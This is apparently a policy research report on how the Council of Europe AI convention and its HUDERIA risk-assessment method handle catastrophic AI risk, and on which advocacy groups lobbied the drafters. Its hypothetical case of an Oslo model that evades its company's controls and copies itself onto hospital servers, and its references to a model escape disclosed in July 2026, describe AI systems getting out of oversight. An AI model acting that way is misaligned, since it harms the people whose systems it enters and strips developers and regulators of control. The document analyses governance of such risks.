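| Health | A duty to take measures to preserve it | No such duty | A mention in the preamble |
| Safety | Adequate safety and robustness requirements | Measures to promote reliability, which "could include" security requirements | Safety "by design" in the explanatory report |
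| Whistle-blowers | A duty to protect them | No such duty | "One option, in some cases" in the explanatory report |
| Testing | Before first use, if appropriate | Before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate | Possible access for independent auditors |

Only the provision on testing became clearly stronger. Most of the others moved from an article to the preamble or the explanatory report, where they are not binding. In the December text, however, nearly all of these provisions were in square brackets, which marked disputed wording. The duty to preserve health was not in brackets but was still dropped.

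A state might have relied on that duty to regulate a model that helps people engineer a pandemic, without having to show that the model had made a decision about anyone. The drafters probably had more ordinary harms in mind, but the wording was broad enough to cover catastrophes too.

The loss of reversibility is less serious than it looks because a general article in both versions already called for states to consider the severity and probability of harm, and severity can cover irreversible harm. But a government that thinks extinction very unlikely can now point to "probability" in the risk-management article as well, and no article gives extra weight to permanent harm.

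The December wording would have required states to have some working mechanism for imposing bans, though perhaps not one strong enough to stop a frontier developer. Under the adopted wording, officials can write an assessment, conclude that no ban is needed, and leave the law unchanged.

### What the treaty requires and what it leaves open

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other companies, the party must "address risks and impacts" from AI, but can do so either by applying the convention's own rules or by taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report allows voluntary measures and does not require new legislation. Stoyanova finds it hard to say how the two choices differ in practice.

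In April 2024, the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly called the separate approach to private companies a "significant loophole", according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. It also thought this approach contradicted states' positive obligations to protect people from companies. The European Commission had tried to keep companies within the convention's scope.

Article 16, on risk management, requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of actual and potential harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing. A government that takes loss of control seriously could use this article to justify strict rules for frontier developers.

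Another government could comply without doing anything about frontier models, because the measures need only be "graduated and differentiated". The explanatory report lets states concentrate detailed assessments on categories of systems that they define in advance, which might be hiring and welfare software. The article also directs attention to a system's "context and intended use", which works well for a tool that sorts job applications. But a general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and escaping would not be among the intended ones.

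How to grade an extreme harm is also left to the state, since nobody has to use HUDERIA, the Council's own impact-assessment method.

Article 16(4) lets each party decide which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and so which it must consider banning. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and suggests checking whether other measures would reduce the risk. Both ideas come from the 2022 draft, which made them part of a duty to ban, but they are now advice on when to consider a ban. The report also recommends reviewing bans so that states can lift them when the danger has fallen.

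Article 26 of the convention requires each party to have at least one independent body or other mechanism to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This could support a well-staffed AI inspectorate, but the mechanism oversees the state's obligations, and the article does not explicitly require a power to enter a laboratory or stop a training run. Stoyanova adds that the explanatory report calls for independence from governments and legislatures but does not mention companies. This omission is worrying if inspectors rely on a few developers for their technical knowledge.

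Among these texts, the explanatory report's commentary on Article 15, which covers procedural safeguards, comes closest to addressing loss of control. According to the commentary, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that an AI system has constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its operator. This wording closely follows a recital in the EU's AI Act, so it probably comes from product-safety law. It appears only in the commentary, not in the treaty, and applies to systems that make or inform decisions affecting human rights.

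### Defence, national security and research

The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so they may have had little choice. As a result, the treaty would not cover an AI system used in nuclear command, however great the danger.

A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it must still respect international law. In December the negotiators were considering several versions of this exception, most of which referred to "essential" interests. Dropping that word made it easier for a government to claim the exception. If a model has both civilian and security uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones.

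The drafters also considered several options for research. One would have excluded it unless testing or other use of a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Another would have stated that the convention covered research. The compromise, Article 3(3), excludes systems not yet available for use, except during risky testing, so it leaves out much of the period in which a frontier developer might first lose control of a model.

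The final text still gives some attention to research. Parties should exchange useful information about significant risks, including those arising in research (Article 25), and each party is "called upon" to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI (Article 13). The explanatory report gives a good reason for such environments: some risks can be dealt with effectively only at the design stage.

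### A model that escapes from a private laboratory

Suppose a company in Oslo trains a frontier model for commercial use, the model learns to evade the company's controls, and the convention is in force and ratified by Norway. This is a favourable case for applying the convention because Norway has promised to apply the convention's own rules to companies.

While the company trains the model on sealed computers, the research exclusion applies, so Norway has no duty under Article 16 to make the company assess the risk of escape. If the government hears that the model is evading its controls, it should share useful information with other parties "as appropriate". But the convention does not specifically require the company to tell the government.

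If the company tests the model with an internet connection, the test could interfere with other people's rights, and the research exclusion would no longer apply. Norway would then need measures to identify and reduce the risk. It is debatable whether a training run in which the model can act online also counts as "testing or similar activities". A cautious regulator could argue that it does, since the effect on outsiders would be the same.

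The bigger problem is that the exclusion depends on a judgement about containment, which the company will usually make first. Containment can fail, as it did in the escape that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. Until a model gets out, its developer could honestly believe that the test threatened nobody.

Suppose the model copies itself onto a hospital's servers. It is plainly affecting other people, so the research exclusion is hard to defend. Norway must have measures that seek to ensure that the harm is "adequately addressed", and someone must be accountable for it. Patients whose rights the incident violated should have a remedy. But the convention doesn't require Norway to have a team ready to shut the model down, or to warn other countries within a certain time. The clause on bans also helps little, because nobody is using the escaped model.

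The result also depends on where the laboratory is. Ukraine's measures for companies could be voluntary. The EU's declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them, so it does not clearly include a laboratory that has only trained a model. If the company in Oslo had been working on national defence, the convention would not have applied at any stage.

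According to the explanatory report, a system that developers later release should in principle comply with the convention in its design and development too. This gives a company that plans to sell its model some further incentive to keep good safety records during training. The incentive is weaker for a company that intends to keep its most powerful model for internal use.

### Whether the drafters lost something or never had it

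Stoyanova concludes that the drafters lowered the concrete level of protection during the negotiations, citing the removal of specific rights, the indirect treatment of companies and the weaker role of national supervisors, among other changes. She does not think that deleting risk categories necessarily weakened the treaty's obligations, because categories can let systems escape stricter rules. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task can avoid being classed as high-risk.

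Her point about categories applies less well to catastrophic risk. Rules for "high-risk" systems may leave gaps in borderline cases, but the June 2022 draft also provided for outright bans, which nothing in the final treaty replaces.

On the available evidence, the texts never explicitly mentioned catastrophe. They did contain provisions that could help address it, but these became much weaker during drafting. If any observer asked for a clause on catastrophe, the published drafts did not include it.

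The drafters seem to have been reducing firm obligations generally. They also dropped the right to human review and the right to see records, which rights language should have protected if it protected anything, so rights language does not convincingly explain most of the losses. Some critics blamed the participation of non-member states such as the United States, but Stoyanova considers any one state's influence difficult to document.

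The dropped duty to protect health is the best evidence for the dilution claim. When negotiators removed it, they added a passage to the preamble that separates the "specific challenges" the convention addresses from "wider risks and impacts", including those to human health, which it only encourages states to consider. The explanatory report also limits the convention's purpose to the Council's mandate, and health is not one of the three subjects in the treaty's title. The duty seems to have been dropped because the treaty is about human rights. But some states may simply have wanted fewer duties, since the drafters moved the disputed reference to the environment in the same way.

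A comparison with the AI Act also suggests that the convention's framing affected what it covered. The Act has rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024, the month CAI finished its work, so events and timing can't explain why only the Act covers such risk. But the Act is a long regulation for a single market, while CAI was writing general principles for countries as different as Japan and Uruguay, so the choice of a framework convention may have mattered as much as the focus on rights.

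Stoyanova argues that the AI convention gives states a positive obligation to regulate companies, which can include preventing harm in advance. She also expects its principles to influence human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights does use other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. A claimant who argued that a government had failed to contain a dangerous model could cite Article 16 of the AI convention as evidence that governments accept a duty to assess AI risks beforehand. The government would reply that, according to the explanatory report, the AI convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations.

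### Signatures and ratification as of December 2026

The convention is not in force. In late October 2026 it still needed four of the five required ratifications, according to the Dutch treaty database. At least three months must pass after the fifth, so the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

Fifteen of the signatories are Council members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). Rotenberg's figure of 37 signatories in January 2025 is higher because it counts all 27 EU member states separately, although none of them has signed individually.

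The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

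Ratification changes little for companies in the EU, because the EU will implement the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws. The convention would add more in a country with no comparable law, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which host several of the leading developers, have not ratified it.

Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting, expects the American decision to influence other countries outside the Council. The US State Department has described the convention as a baseline for AI activities "by governments", which suggests that it did not see the treaty mainly as a way to regulate companies. China cannot sign now because it did not take part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party agreed to invite it.

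The parties could still add catastrophic risk later. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and a conference of the parties could propose an amendment. The conference cannot meet until the convention is in force, and every party would have to accept an amendment.

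## How the Council of Europe's impact assessment grades catastrophic harm

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves the grading of risks to each state, but the Council offers HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The original proposal for HUDERIA had a category called "catastrophic harm" and a formula for scoring it. The version that the Council's AI committee adopted in 2024 has neither.

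### Who uses HUDERIA and what it produces

Public bodies and companies can use HUDERIA at any time from planning an AI system to retiring it. The current edition, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), has four steps:

1. In the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), a team describes the system's purpose and setting, lists the features that make harm more likely, and makes a first estimate of each possible harm. It then decides whether to go ahead with the system and how much more assessment it needs.
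2. Stakeholder engagement produces information from people whom the system may affect.
3. The risk and impact assessment produces a detailed judgement of each harm.
4. The mitigation plan sets out what the team will do about the harms, who is responsible, what remedies people will have, and how the team will monitor the results.

Teams may change the order of the steps or leave some out.

### How the original proposal scored harm

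CAHAI, the committee that studied whether an AI treaty was feasible, asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national data science and AI institute, to design the method. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposed a much more prescriptive version than the one in use now.

A team would begin with a long questionnaire about risk factors. A few answers meant that it should stop, for example if the system had no legal basis. The team would then rate the likelihood of 40 possible harms, and the questionnaire would automatically work out a score for each from three scales:

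| Scale | Categories and scores |
|---|---|
| Gravity | Moderate or minor (1), serious (2), critical (3), catastrophic (4) |
| People affected | Up to 10,000 (0.5), up to 100,000 (1), up to 1,000,000 (1.5), over 1,000,000 (2) |
| Likelihood | Unlikely (1), possible (2), likely (3), very likely (4) |

The formula simply adds them:

> Risk index number = gravity + people affected + likelihood

A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The numbers are ranks, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. Leslie and colleagues chose to add the scores because they regarded the categories as roughly logarithmic, meaning each step up multiplies the danger. They also wanted severity, which combines gravity and the number of people affected, to count for more than likelihood.

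The gravest category, which scores 4 for gravity, starts well below what most people would call a catastrophe. It includes any harm that leads to "the deprivation of the right to life", so a single death would score the same as human extinction. It also covers irreversible injury, loss of liberty such as wrongful imprisonment, loss of the welfare of entire communities, catastrophic harm to democracy or the rule of law, and harm to the biosphere.

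### Three examples

Suppose a government uses a biased system to decide benefit claims from 400,000 people. Claimants it wrongly refuses fall into lasting poverty, a critical harm that the team considers likely.

Suppose a company sells software that recommends drug doses for three million patients, and the same fatal error could recur in many hospitals. Death is a catastrophic harm, and the team considers it possible.

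Finally, a developer is training a model that might escape its control and kill everyone. The team considers this unlikely.

| Example | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Total | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased benefits system | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |
| Repeated fatal medical error | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Very high |
| Unlikely loss of control | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |

Human extinction gets the lowest score of the three, half a point below the benefits system.

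One reason is that the scale treats any number of people above a million the same. Below that, each tenfold increase adds half a point. A loss of control that affected exactly one million people would score 6.5 in total, and one that affected all eight billion would score 7. If the scale had kept adding half a point for each tenfold increase, eight billion people would have scored 3.5 for the number affected, bringing the total to 8.5, which is very high risk.

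The scale is also unsuited to this purpose because it counts everyone the system would affect if the project grew as planned, not everyone a particular fault would harm. The medical software would score 2 whether the error killed forty patients or a million.

The likelihood scale gives extra weight to very improbable catastrophes because its lowest score above zero, "Unlikely", covers everything from low to highly improbable risks. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore scores the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance. A team could give a zero only if it was certain that the harm did not apply to its system.

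However, an unlikely harm can never score more than 7, so it never counts as a very high risk. This matters most for the decision to stop a project, since the recommendations for managing high and very high risks are otherwise much the same. When a risk is very high, the team should consult experts and stakeholders on whether it is unacceptable, whereas when a risk is high, they discuss whether it is tolerable and how to reduce it.

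Leslie and colleagues included a useful safeguard. If a harm was unlikely but still scored as moderate or high, experts and stakeholders had to confirm that its probability was low, so a developer could not dismiss loss of control on its own judgement. If the experts rated it possible rather than unlikely, the total would rise to 8. The July 2026 escapes might persuade them to do so, although a developer could still argue that a global catastrophe was unlikely.

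The thresholds needed more work before anyone relied on them. The proposal gives a serious and likely harm to fewer than 10,000 people as an example of "high" risk, but the formula scores it 5.5, which is moderate. The rules on oversight boards are also inconsistent. The summary recommends a board for large projects with effects lasting more than ten years, but only if some harm is at least possible. The questionnaire recommends one for any system that could affect more than 100,000 people for over 60 years, regardless of how likely harm is.

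### Why severity came first

The scores were only meant to show how much further work a project needed. In the full assessment that followed, the team and the people affected would reassess gravity using the same four categories. They would also estimate how many people each harm could reach, this time without a cap, and how far it could be repaired.

Probability would be secondary at most. Leslie and colleagues took this approach from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. A team using the assessment would therefore address an unlikely extinction before a likely refusal of benefits.

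This is good evidence that the drafters carried over existing practice, because human rights assessments already put severity first, which gives priority to catastrophic risks.

### What survived in the adopted version

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which its AI committee adopted on 28 November 2024, keeps the variables but drops the scales.

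| | 2021 proposal | 2024 methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Four categories, up to "catastrophic" | "Scale", with no categories |
| People affected | Four bands, capped at over a million | "Scope", with no bands |
| Whether anyone can repair the harm | Only in the full assessment | "Reversibility", from the first step |
| Likelihood | Four levels | "Probability", with no levels |
| How to combine them | Addition | Authorities or project teams decide |
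| An unlikely but grave harm | Experts and stakeholders confirm the low probability | The team may end the assessment |

The last change weakens the assessment of catastrophic risk the most. The 2024 text lets a team skip the remaining steps if the impacts it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely". Either is enough, so a team that thinks extinction is unlikely can stop there without an outside check. In practice, a frontier model has plenty of likely harms, such as bias, that would keep the assessment going, but the team could then spend its time on those instead of extinction.

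The adopted version also has teams use both probability and severity to decide which harms to deal with first, whereas the proposal had them use severity. It no longer includes the precautionary principle, which Leslie and colleagues had used to justify assuming the worst case.

Some changes to the method help. Considering reversibility from the start should draw attention to harms that nobody can undo. The method also now includes "zero questions" on whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, including the risk of misuse. After answering them, a team can conclude that it should not develop the system.

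Teams that want a formula can still design their own. The Council of Europe suggests they account for grave harm to a few people, slight harm to many, and widespread, lasting harm to democracy and the rule of law. The list omits grave harm to a great many people, perhaps because the drafters thought it too obvious to mention.

The committee gave no specific reason for dropping the scales. It wanted a flexible method that would work alongside other frameworks, such as those of the EU and the US standards agency NIST, and a fixed formula would have made that harder. It also dropped the scores for discrimination and privacy, so rights language is unlikely to be the reason. If anything, the method gave less weight to catastrophic risk as it moved away from human rights practice and towards ordinary risk management, which weighs severity against probability.

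### The guidance added in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the committee adopted the first supporting materials, lists of risk factors, sensitive sectors and areas of concern. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), delegations recalled the "non-binding and inspirational character" of this guidance. The ministers' decision, in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), was only to take note of it, although the published edition says that they approved it in February 2026.

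The new materials restore neither the scores nor the "catastrophic" category, but they give examples of system sizes. A chatbot at a charity with 60 employees is small, a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million people is large, and an identity platform for more than 50 million is very large. The identity platform is well above the old cap, but the materials give no advice on how much more weight the largest system deserves.

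The new materials are less ambitious than the proposal in how they treat time. The proposal had a separate category for effects lasting more than 60 years, across future generations. The new materials' example of a long-term effect is software that sorts visa and citizenship applications.

### Whether it can assess a general-purpose model before release

HUDERIA works best when a team knows what a system is for and whom it will affect. A hospital buying diagnostic software can know both, but the developer of a general-purpose model can know them only in part before release, because customers will find uses the developer did not plan.

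A team can start the assessment before it builds anything. It can also use the method during training despite the convention's exclusion for research, because the method is voluntary.

The Council of Europe also lists several risk factors that fit a frontier model:

- The system rests on techniques that are hard to predict or verify, with large language models as an example.
- It has a high level of autonomy.
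- People could repurpose it, or its capabilities could grow.
- Malicious actors could misuse it.
- It lacks built-in limits that stop it from "autonomously exceeding its intended scope".

A conscientious developer could describe much of the danger of losing control under these headings. But the method does not test whether a model can copy itself, break out of a sealed environment, or do other things relevant to that danger, and no result requires a developer to stop. Leslie and colleagues had warned that "exponential increases in the efficacy of existing AI technologies" could create unexpected risks, and wanted regular revisions to keep up.

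HUDERIA could be more useful to a developer that treats its own internal use of a model as the context. Suppose the developer lets an unreleased model write code and run experiments on company servers. The purpose is clear, the operators are its own staff, and the people at risk include the owners of any outside system the model could reach. The developer could examine what the model has access to and whether staff could stop it in time. It would need another assessment before release, since customers might connect the model to things the developer never would.

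Leaving the assessment to those customers would not be enough. A hospital assessing a chatbot will look at its effects on patients, but it cannot find out whether the underlying model might escape from its developer.

Consultation would contribute less than usual to an assessment of catastrophic harm. HUDERIA directs teams towards people who are disproportionately at risk or especially vulnerable. This is sensible for a benefits system but gives little guidance when everyone might die. A frontier developer would mainly need outside specialists who could test its claims about containment. HUDERIA encourages teams to consider bringing in experts, but its example is an expert in human rights law.

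For the early trials, which were on a smaller scale, the Council of Europe reported a pilot with Ukrainian AI and blockchain start-ups and a training workshop on cybercrime in Bucharest, but mentioned no frontier developer. A frontier developer using HUDERIA could choose its own scoring method and decide for itself whether the benefits of its model outweighed the risk to everyone else.

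## What organisations working on existential risk told the drafters

Drafters may have left catastrophic risk out of these texts because nobody asked them to include it. The Council of Europe's records suggest that hardly anyone did. One research centre on existential risk responded to the Council's 2021 consultation, but its response did not mention catastrophe. No organisation devoted to existential risk was on the list of observers when governments finished the treaty in March 2024.

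### Where these organisations appear in the records

The most likely participants were the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The Future Society, the Simon Institute in Geneva, and Good Ancestors in Australia are three smaller bodies that also advise governments on advanced AI.

| Process | Records checked | Existential-risk organisations found |
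|---|---|---|
| UNESCO consultation, 2020 | None of the individual replies | Unknown |
| UNESCO negotiations, 2021 | Rapporteur's report | None mentioned |
| Council of Europe consultation (CAHAI), 2021 | Contents lists of all three volumes of replies | The Cambridge centre |
| Council of Europe negotiations (CAI), 2022–2024 | Standing observers and the March 2024 attendance list | None devoted to the subject, three with related interests |
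| UN human rights office, Australia and Brazil | None | Unknown |

UNESCO's consultation is the most important gap. The experts cut the phrase "catastrophic harms" after the consultation, and some of the 50,000 comments could well have come from people who wanted to keep it. UN agencies sent a joint contribution in July 2020, which the UN human rights office helped write, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*.

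The 2021 negotiations had 49 observers. UNESCO's rapporteur described an intervention by only one non-governmental observer, an association of university professors that wanted more support for teachers. The rapporteur also reproduced the draft's list of outside initiatives it acknowledged, including the Montreal and Toronto declarations on AI. The list omits the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. But the list gives only examples, so the experts may have known the principles and chosen to cite others.

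### The Cambridge centre's reply

CAHAI, the committee that studied whether a treaty was feasible, ran its survey in the spring of 2021. It received 260 submissions, 234 of them from Europe, according to *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Respondents included Volkswagen and the Malta Tourism Authority. ECNL represented international non-governmental organisations in the later negotiations.

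The Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021) includes the Cambridge centre's reply, dated 8 May. The other two volumes, *F to M* (2021) and *N to Z* (2021), list no reply from the other five organisations. Oxford's only entry is from the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies how the internet affects society.

Much of the Cambridge reply could have come from a rights group. The centre thought AI posed the greatest threat to human rights in justice, law enforcement and border control, and it selected facial recognition and the scoring of individuals as among the riskiest systems. The reply never refers to catastrophe or extinction, except in the centre's name.

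The Cambridge centre chose a moratorium for systems with a high risk and a low probability of harm, as it did when the probability was high. For the low-probability systems, Moldova's data protection authority preferred binding regulation and a Russian law academy preferred self-regulation. The centre was content with self-regulation for small but likely harms. People who worry about unlikely disasters would answer like this, because they care more about how bad a harm would be than how likely it is.

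It also wanted binding law on AI used for hacking and cyberwarfare, and on deep reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error to earn a reward) in infrastructure. It criticised existing rules as backward-looking and possibly unable to adapt as AI became more capable. It fully agreed that authorities should be able to audit code, but had no opinion on whether people should have a right to human review of an algorithm's decision, a standard request from rights groups.

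The same centre wrote differently to a UK parliamentary committee that had asked what "extreme risk" meant. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues said the centre was dedicated to risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and defined global catastrophic and existential risks.

The questions probably explain much of the difference. CAHAI took its topics from its feasibility study and asked repeatedly about risks to "human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Experts on extinction responded by writing about rights, which is some evidence for the dilution claim at a stage before any treaty draft existed. But the form was mostly tick-boxes, which discourage unusual answers. It also ended by inviting respondents to raise any other issue in the context of human rights, and the centre left that space blank.

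### Comparing the requests with the treaty

| The centre's request, May 2021 | Did the survey already offer it? | Treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | Yes, in different words | The Council describes the treaty as "essentially technology-neutral" |
| A moratorium on high risks, even at low probability | Yes | States assess the need for a moratorium or ban |
| Reports to authorities of flaws that could violate rights | Yes | No specific duty on companies to report |
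| Government capacity to measure and track AI development | No | Oversight bodies need expertise, but they oversee the state's own obligations |
| Early-warning signs of disruptive progress | No | Only an exchange of information about significant risks |
| Ways to verify developers' claims about their systems | No | Documentation and some testing, but no specific duty to verify claims |

The treaty's first full draft, in June 2022, was closer than the final text to the centre's position on high-risk systems because it included a duty to ban some of them.

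The words "moratorium or ban" in Article 16(4) are weak evidence of the centre's influence, because CAHAI's form already offered "subject to moratorium" as a possible answer and other respondents ticked it too. The Alliance for Inclusive AI, a Swiss group concerned with gender and race, chose it for low risks with a high probability. Technology neutrality is even weaker evidence, because the idea was already in CAHAI's 2020 feasibility study. The centre objected only to defining AI by comparison with human cognitive abilities, which some systems surpass.

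The centre's own ideas did worst. If a later draft had required states to watch for early-warning signs of disruptive progress, that would have been better evidence of the centre's influence, particularly if the idea appeared in no earlier draft or other reply. Even then, a government might have thought of it independently or read the academic paper that the centre cited.

Stronger evidence would show how the idea reached the text, such as a government amendment copied from the submission, a credit in a meeting report, or a drafter's account. Some of this can be checked, because the Council of Europe published an analysis of the consultation, and its page *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* links to attendance lists for every plenary and reports on all but the first. But governments' positions in the treaty talks are mostly secret, so an amendment's origin may be impossible to trace.

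### Who was in the treaty talks

Companies had more places than campaigners from the beginning. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 129 participants, including 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. CAI, which negotiated the treaty, kept CAHAI's observers and let others apply. Observers could attend but not vote, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

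The Council of Europe says 68 outside representatives took part in the talks but does not name them. The nearest substitute is its *List of Participants* (2024) for the final negotiating session, from 11 to 14 March. It includes about 60 companies and other non-state organisations, fewer than half of which sent anyone. Google, Meta and Microsoft had places but sent nobody, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

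None of these organisations exists mainly to reduce catastrophic risk. Three come closest:

- The Future Society had been an observer since CAHAI's time but sent nobody that week.
- Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank with an interest in AI safety, sent its founder.
- The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, sent its president and a member of its working group on AI.

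A brief search found no submission to CAI from any of the three, so it is unclear whether they raised catastrophic risk. In comments on a different text, the UN's Pact for the Future, the World Federalist Movement called for a global framework for AI "as a matter of urgency". The March list covers only one of the ten negotiating plenaries, so an organisation missing from it could have attended an earlier one.

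### What the other observers wanted

Rights groups were much better organised. ECNL (2021) circulated model answers to CAHAI's survey so that others could reply in the way that best promoted human rights. During the negotiations, civil society groups stressed decisions about who is hired, who receives benefits and who goes to prison. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, asked CAI to consult the Council's bioethics committee about brain implants.

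By the end of the negotiations, these organisations had concentrated on scope. About 100 organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (5 March 2024), demanding that the treaty cover companies and public bodies equally and contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Pour Demain signed, but the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the World Federalist Movement did not.

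The letter does not mention catastrophe, but a campaigner worried only about extinction could still have signed it, because both demands would have made the treaty more useful against catastrophic risk. Frontier developers are companies, and an AI system in nuclear command is a defence system.

The governments mostly refused. The observers had also lost much of their access in January 2023, when CAI restricted its drafting group to potential signatories, though they could still speak in the plenaries. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the excluded groups protested that they had contributed constructively for more than two years. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) concludes that the restricted participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy.

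An existential-risk organisation would also have been excluded, and would have needed a government to propose a clause on its behalf to get one into the working text.

### How far the absence of advocates explains the absence of content

A lack of expertise and advocacy is a good explanation for what the early drafts left out. In 2021 few ministries had anyone working on loss of control. CAHAI received 260 submissions, which contained plenty about facial recognition, but the one specialist centre that replied did not raise loss of control or request a clause on extinction.

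The organisations' warnings are a weaker explanation for the final text, because by then the drafters already knew of the danger from the Bletchley Declaration.

Other texts also show that advocates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a concern to be included. UNESCO's experts wrote "catastrophic harms" into their first version before the public consultation began. The EU's expert group cut down its passage on long-term risk even though one member, Thomas Metzinger, wanted to keep it. In Strasbourg, rights groups with far more people in the room lost on both of their main demands.

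Governments did consider those groups' views, however, because they had to choose between competing versions of the national security exception. No published draft contained competing options on catastrophic risk. Advocates could have made some government explain why it opposed an article on loss of control, even if they failed to win one.

The Future of Life Institute gave feedback on the EU's proposed AI Act in 2021, as the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* records, but is missing from CAHAI's consultation that year. The final Act includes rules on systemic risk, unlike the Council of Europe's treaty. This is consistent with advocacy having influenced the texts, but it is another correlation between what was requested and what was adopted, and the Act's greater length and detail could also explain the difference.

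The advocates' absence needs explaining, because they did approach other official bodies. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded to the EU's 2020 White Paper on AI, arguing for compulsory checks of high-risk systems by independent testing centres. *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, by Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, is a joint proposal to the UN from researchers in Cambridge and Oxford on the international governance of AI. Small organisations have to choose where to spend their time, and a human rights treaty may have looked less promising than a product regulation. If so, the rights framing helped to keep them away. Interviews with their staff could settle this more easily than another search of the drafts.

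In 2026, the committee that succeeded CAI admitted 24 of CAI's former observers, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Former observers could apply in writing, but a new organisation faces a slower process, which requires a hearing before the full committee and then a decision. The Future Society was eligible for the written procedure. The Future of Life Institute would have to ask for a hearing unless it had previously been an observer.

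## What national human rights institutions say about frontier AI

Specialist organisations hardly raised catastrophic risk with the drafters of rights-based texts, but national human rights institutions could have. They are official bodies that advise governments, and their mandate includes the right to life. They have written about AI since at least 2020, mostly about discrimination, surveillance and unexplained decisions. They came closest to addressing catastrophic risk in November 2023, when two European networks asked for an independent risk assessment of every foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model). The networks were concerned about discrimination and other familiar rights harms, not about AI escaping control.

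### What these institutions can do

National law gives each institution its powers, and UN standards called the Paris Principles set out what those powers should be. ENNHRI, the European network of these institutions, and Equinet, a similar network for bodies that enforce discrimination law, summarised the principles in a joint statement of 12 March 2026. The Dutch institution, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the statement to the Dutch senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). According to the statement, the principles include "freedom to address any rights issue". An institution that wanted to write about human extinction would therefore not need a new mandate.

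An institution can use that freedom most easily by giving advice. South Korea's commission, for example, can examine bills before the National Assembly, under the law summarised in UNHCR's *National Human Rights Commission of Korea Act* (2001). But governments can ignore advice or fail to ask for it. The Australian Human Rights Commission complained in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), a submission to the government, that most of the 38 recommendations in its 2021 report on technology had not been implemented. A Korean campaigner interviewed in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* said the government did not consult the national commission about its AI Basic Act.

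Institutions also handle complaints and support court cases, so they know past harms in detail. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. An institution can learn a lot about biased software from such cases, but nothing about whether a developer can contain its most powerful model. ENNHRI's working group on AI also leans towards past harms, since its members share information on the most recent rights violations, according to the Ombudsman of Latvia's *Anete Ilves, Advisor to the Ombudsman on international law and artificial intelligence* (2026).

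An inquiry suits catastrophic risk better, because the institution can choose a subject before anyone has been harmed. The Philippine Commission on Human Rights used one to investigate 47 fossil fuel and cement companies, most of them foreign, over climate change after a 2015 petition from Greenpeace and others. The commission could not order the companies to pay anything, but it concluded in 2022 that they could be held responsible for harm to human rights. An institution in a country without frontier developers could investigate AI companies in the same way.

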